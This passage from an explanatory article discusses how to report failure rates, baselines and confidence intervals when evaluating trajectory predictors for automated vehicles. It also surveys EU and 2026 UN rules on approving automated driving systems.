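The second column counts independent encounters, not frames. Readers can then compare the two shares to see how much the test set over-represents the type, and use them to reweight the results. A developer who doesn't know the road share should write "unknown" instead of copying the test share.

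An evaluation should report both mean error and failure rate because one can change without the other. For example, a model's forecasts of ordinary merges could become slightly more accurate while its failure rate stays the same. The evaluation also has to define a failure, for example as a final error above 2 metres or a wrong prediction of which car goes first. If the model returns several predictions for each scene, the evaluation must state whether it scores the one the model rated most likely or the one closest to what happened.

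The baseline column shows how much the model improves on simple extrapolation. On merging, model X fails much less often than the constant-velocity baseline. On cyclists, the counts are 10 failures against 12, a difference far too small to show any benefit. The baseline must run on the same encounters as the model.

The training-run column matters most if the developer claims that the design is better, but a particular network's own result matters more if the developer plans to install that network. The range of 6% to 15% on cyclists suggests that another training run could give a noticeably different failure rate.

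The last column keeps readers from mistaking a missing result for a pass. The interval for cyclists includes the 10% limit, so the result is inconclusive. If the observed failure rate were 7%, about 385 independent encounters would put the whole interval below the limit. A type with no cases should still have a row, with a zero in the second column.

Developers could also release the error on every test case. Other teams could then compare models case by case and calculate the error on the worst 5% of cases, neither of which they can do from the table alone.

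### What vehicle safety rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to show that a system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. By this standard, excellent motorway driving could not compensate for extra risk to cyclists. Rules for automated vehicles apply to whole driving systems, however, so they don't prescribe which results to report for a trajectory predictor.

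The original 2022 text, which the EU has since amended, suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

The requirements for individual scenarios are much easier to test. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides a pedestrian or cyclist from view, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, most automated vehicles must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision is above 1.64 seconds. The manufacturer must also describe in its application how it selected the scenarios and how uncertain its results are.

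The new UN rules rely more on manufacturers' own arguments that their systems are safe. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their simulations are credible and monitor vehicles after release.

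There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template for countries such as the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, which means around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. For the other version, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

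Both versions centre on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech.

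This flexibility is sensible for systems that differ so much, but it leaves open how many cases are enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 proposal on testing how a system falls back to a safe state. The proposal encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they use, but removes references to statistical methods for calculating sample size. An auditor could still ask for a confidence interval, and without one would struggle to tell a safe system from one tested on too few cases for a failure to appear.

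Work on a second phase began in the autumn. A UK working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provisions for assessing them. Another, from the European Commission, proposes tracking warning signs such as near misses. In its test of two such signs on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time-to-collision with an AUC of 0.832. Those figures seem to pool different kinds of crash. Distance to the vehicle ahead is a natural warning sign for rear-end collisions but could miss a cyclist approaching from the side, so regulators would need results by scenario type for the warning signs as well.
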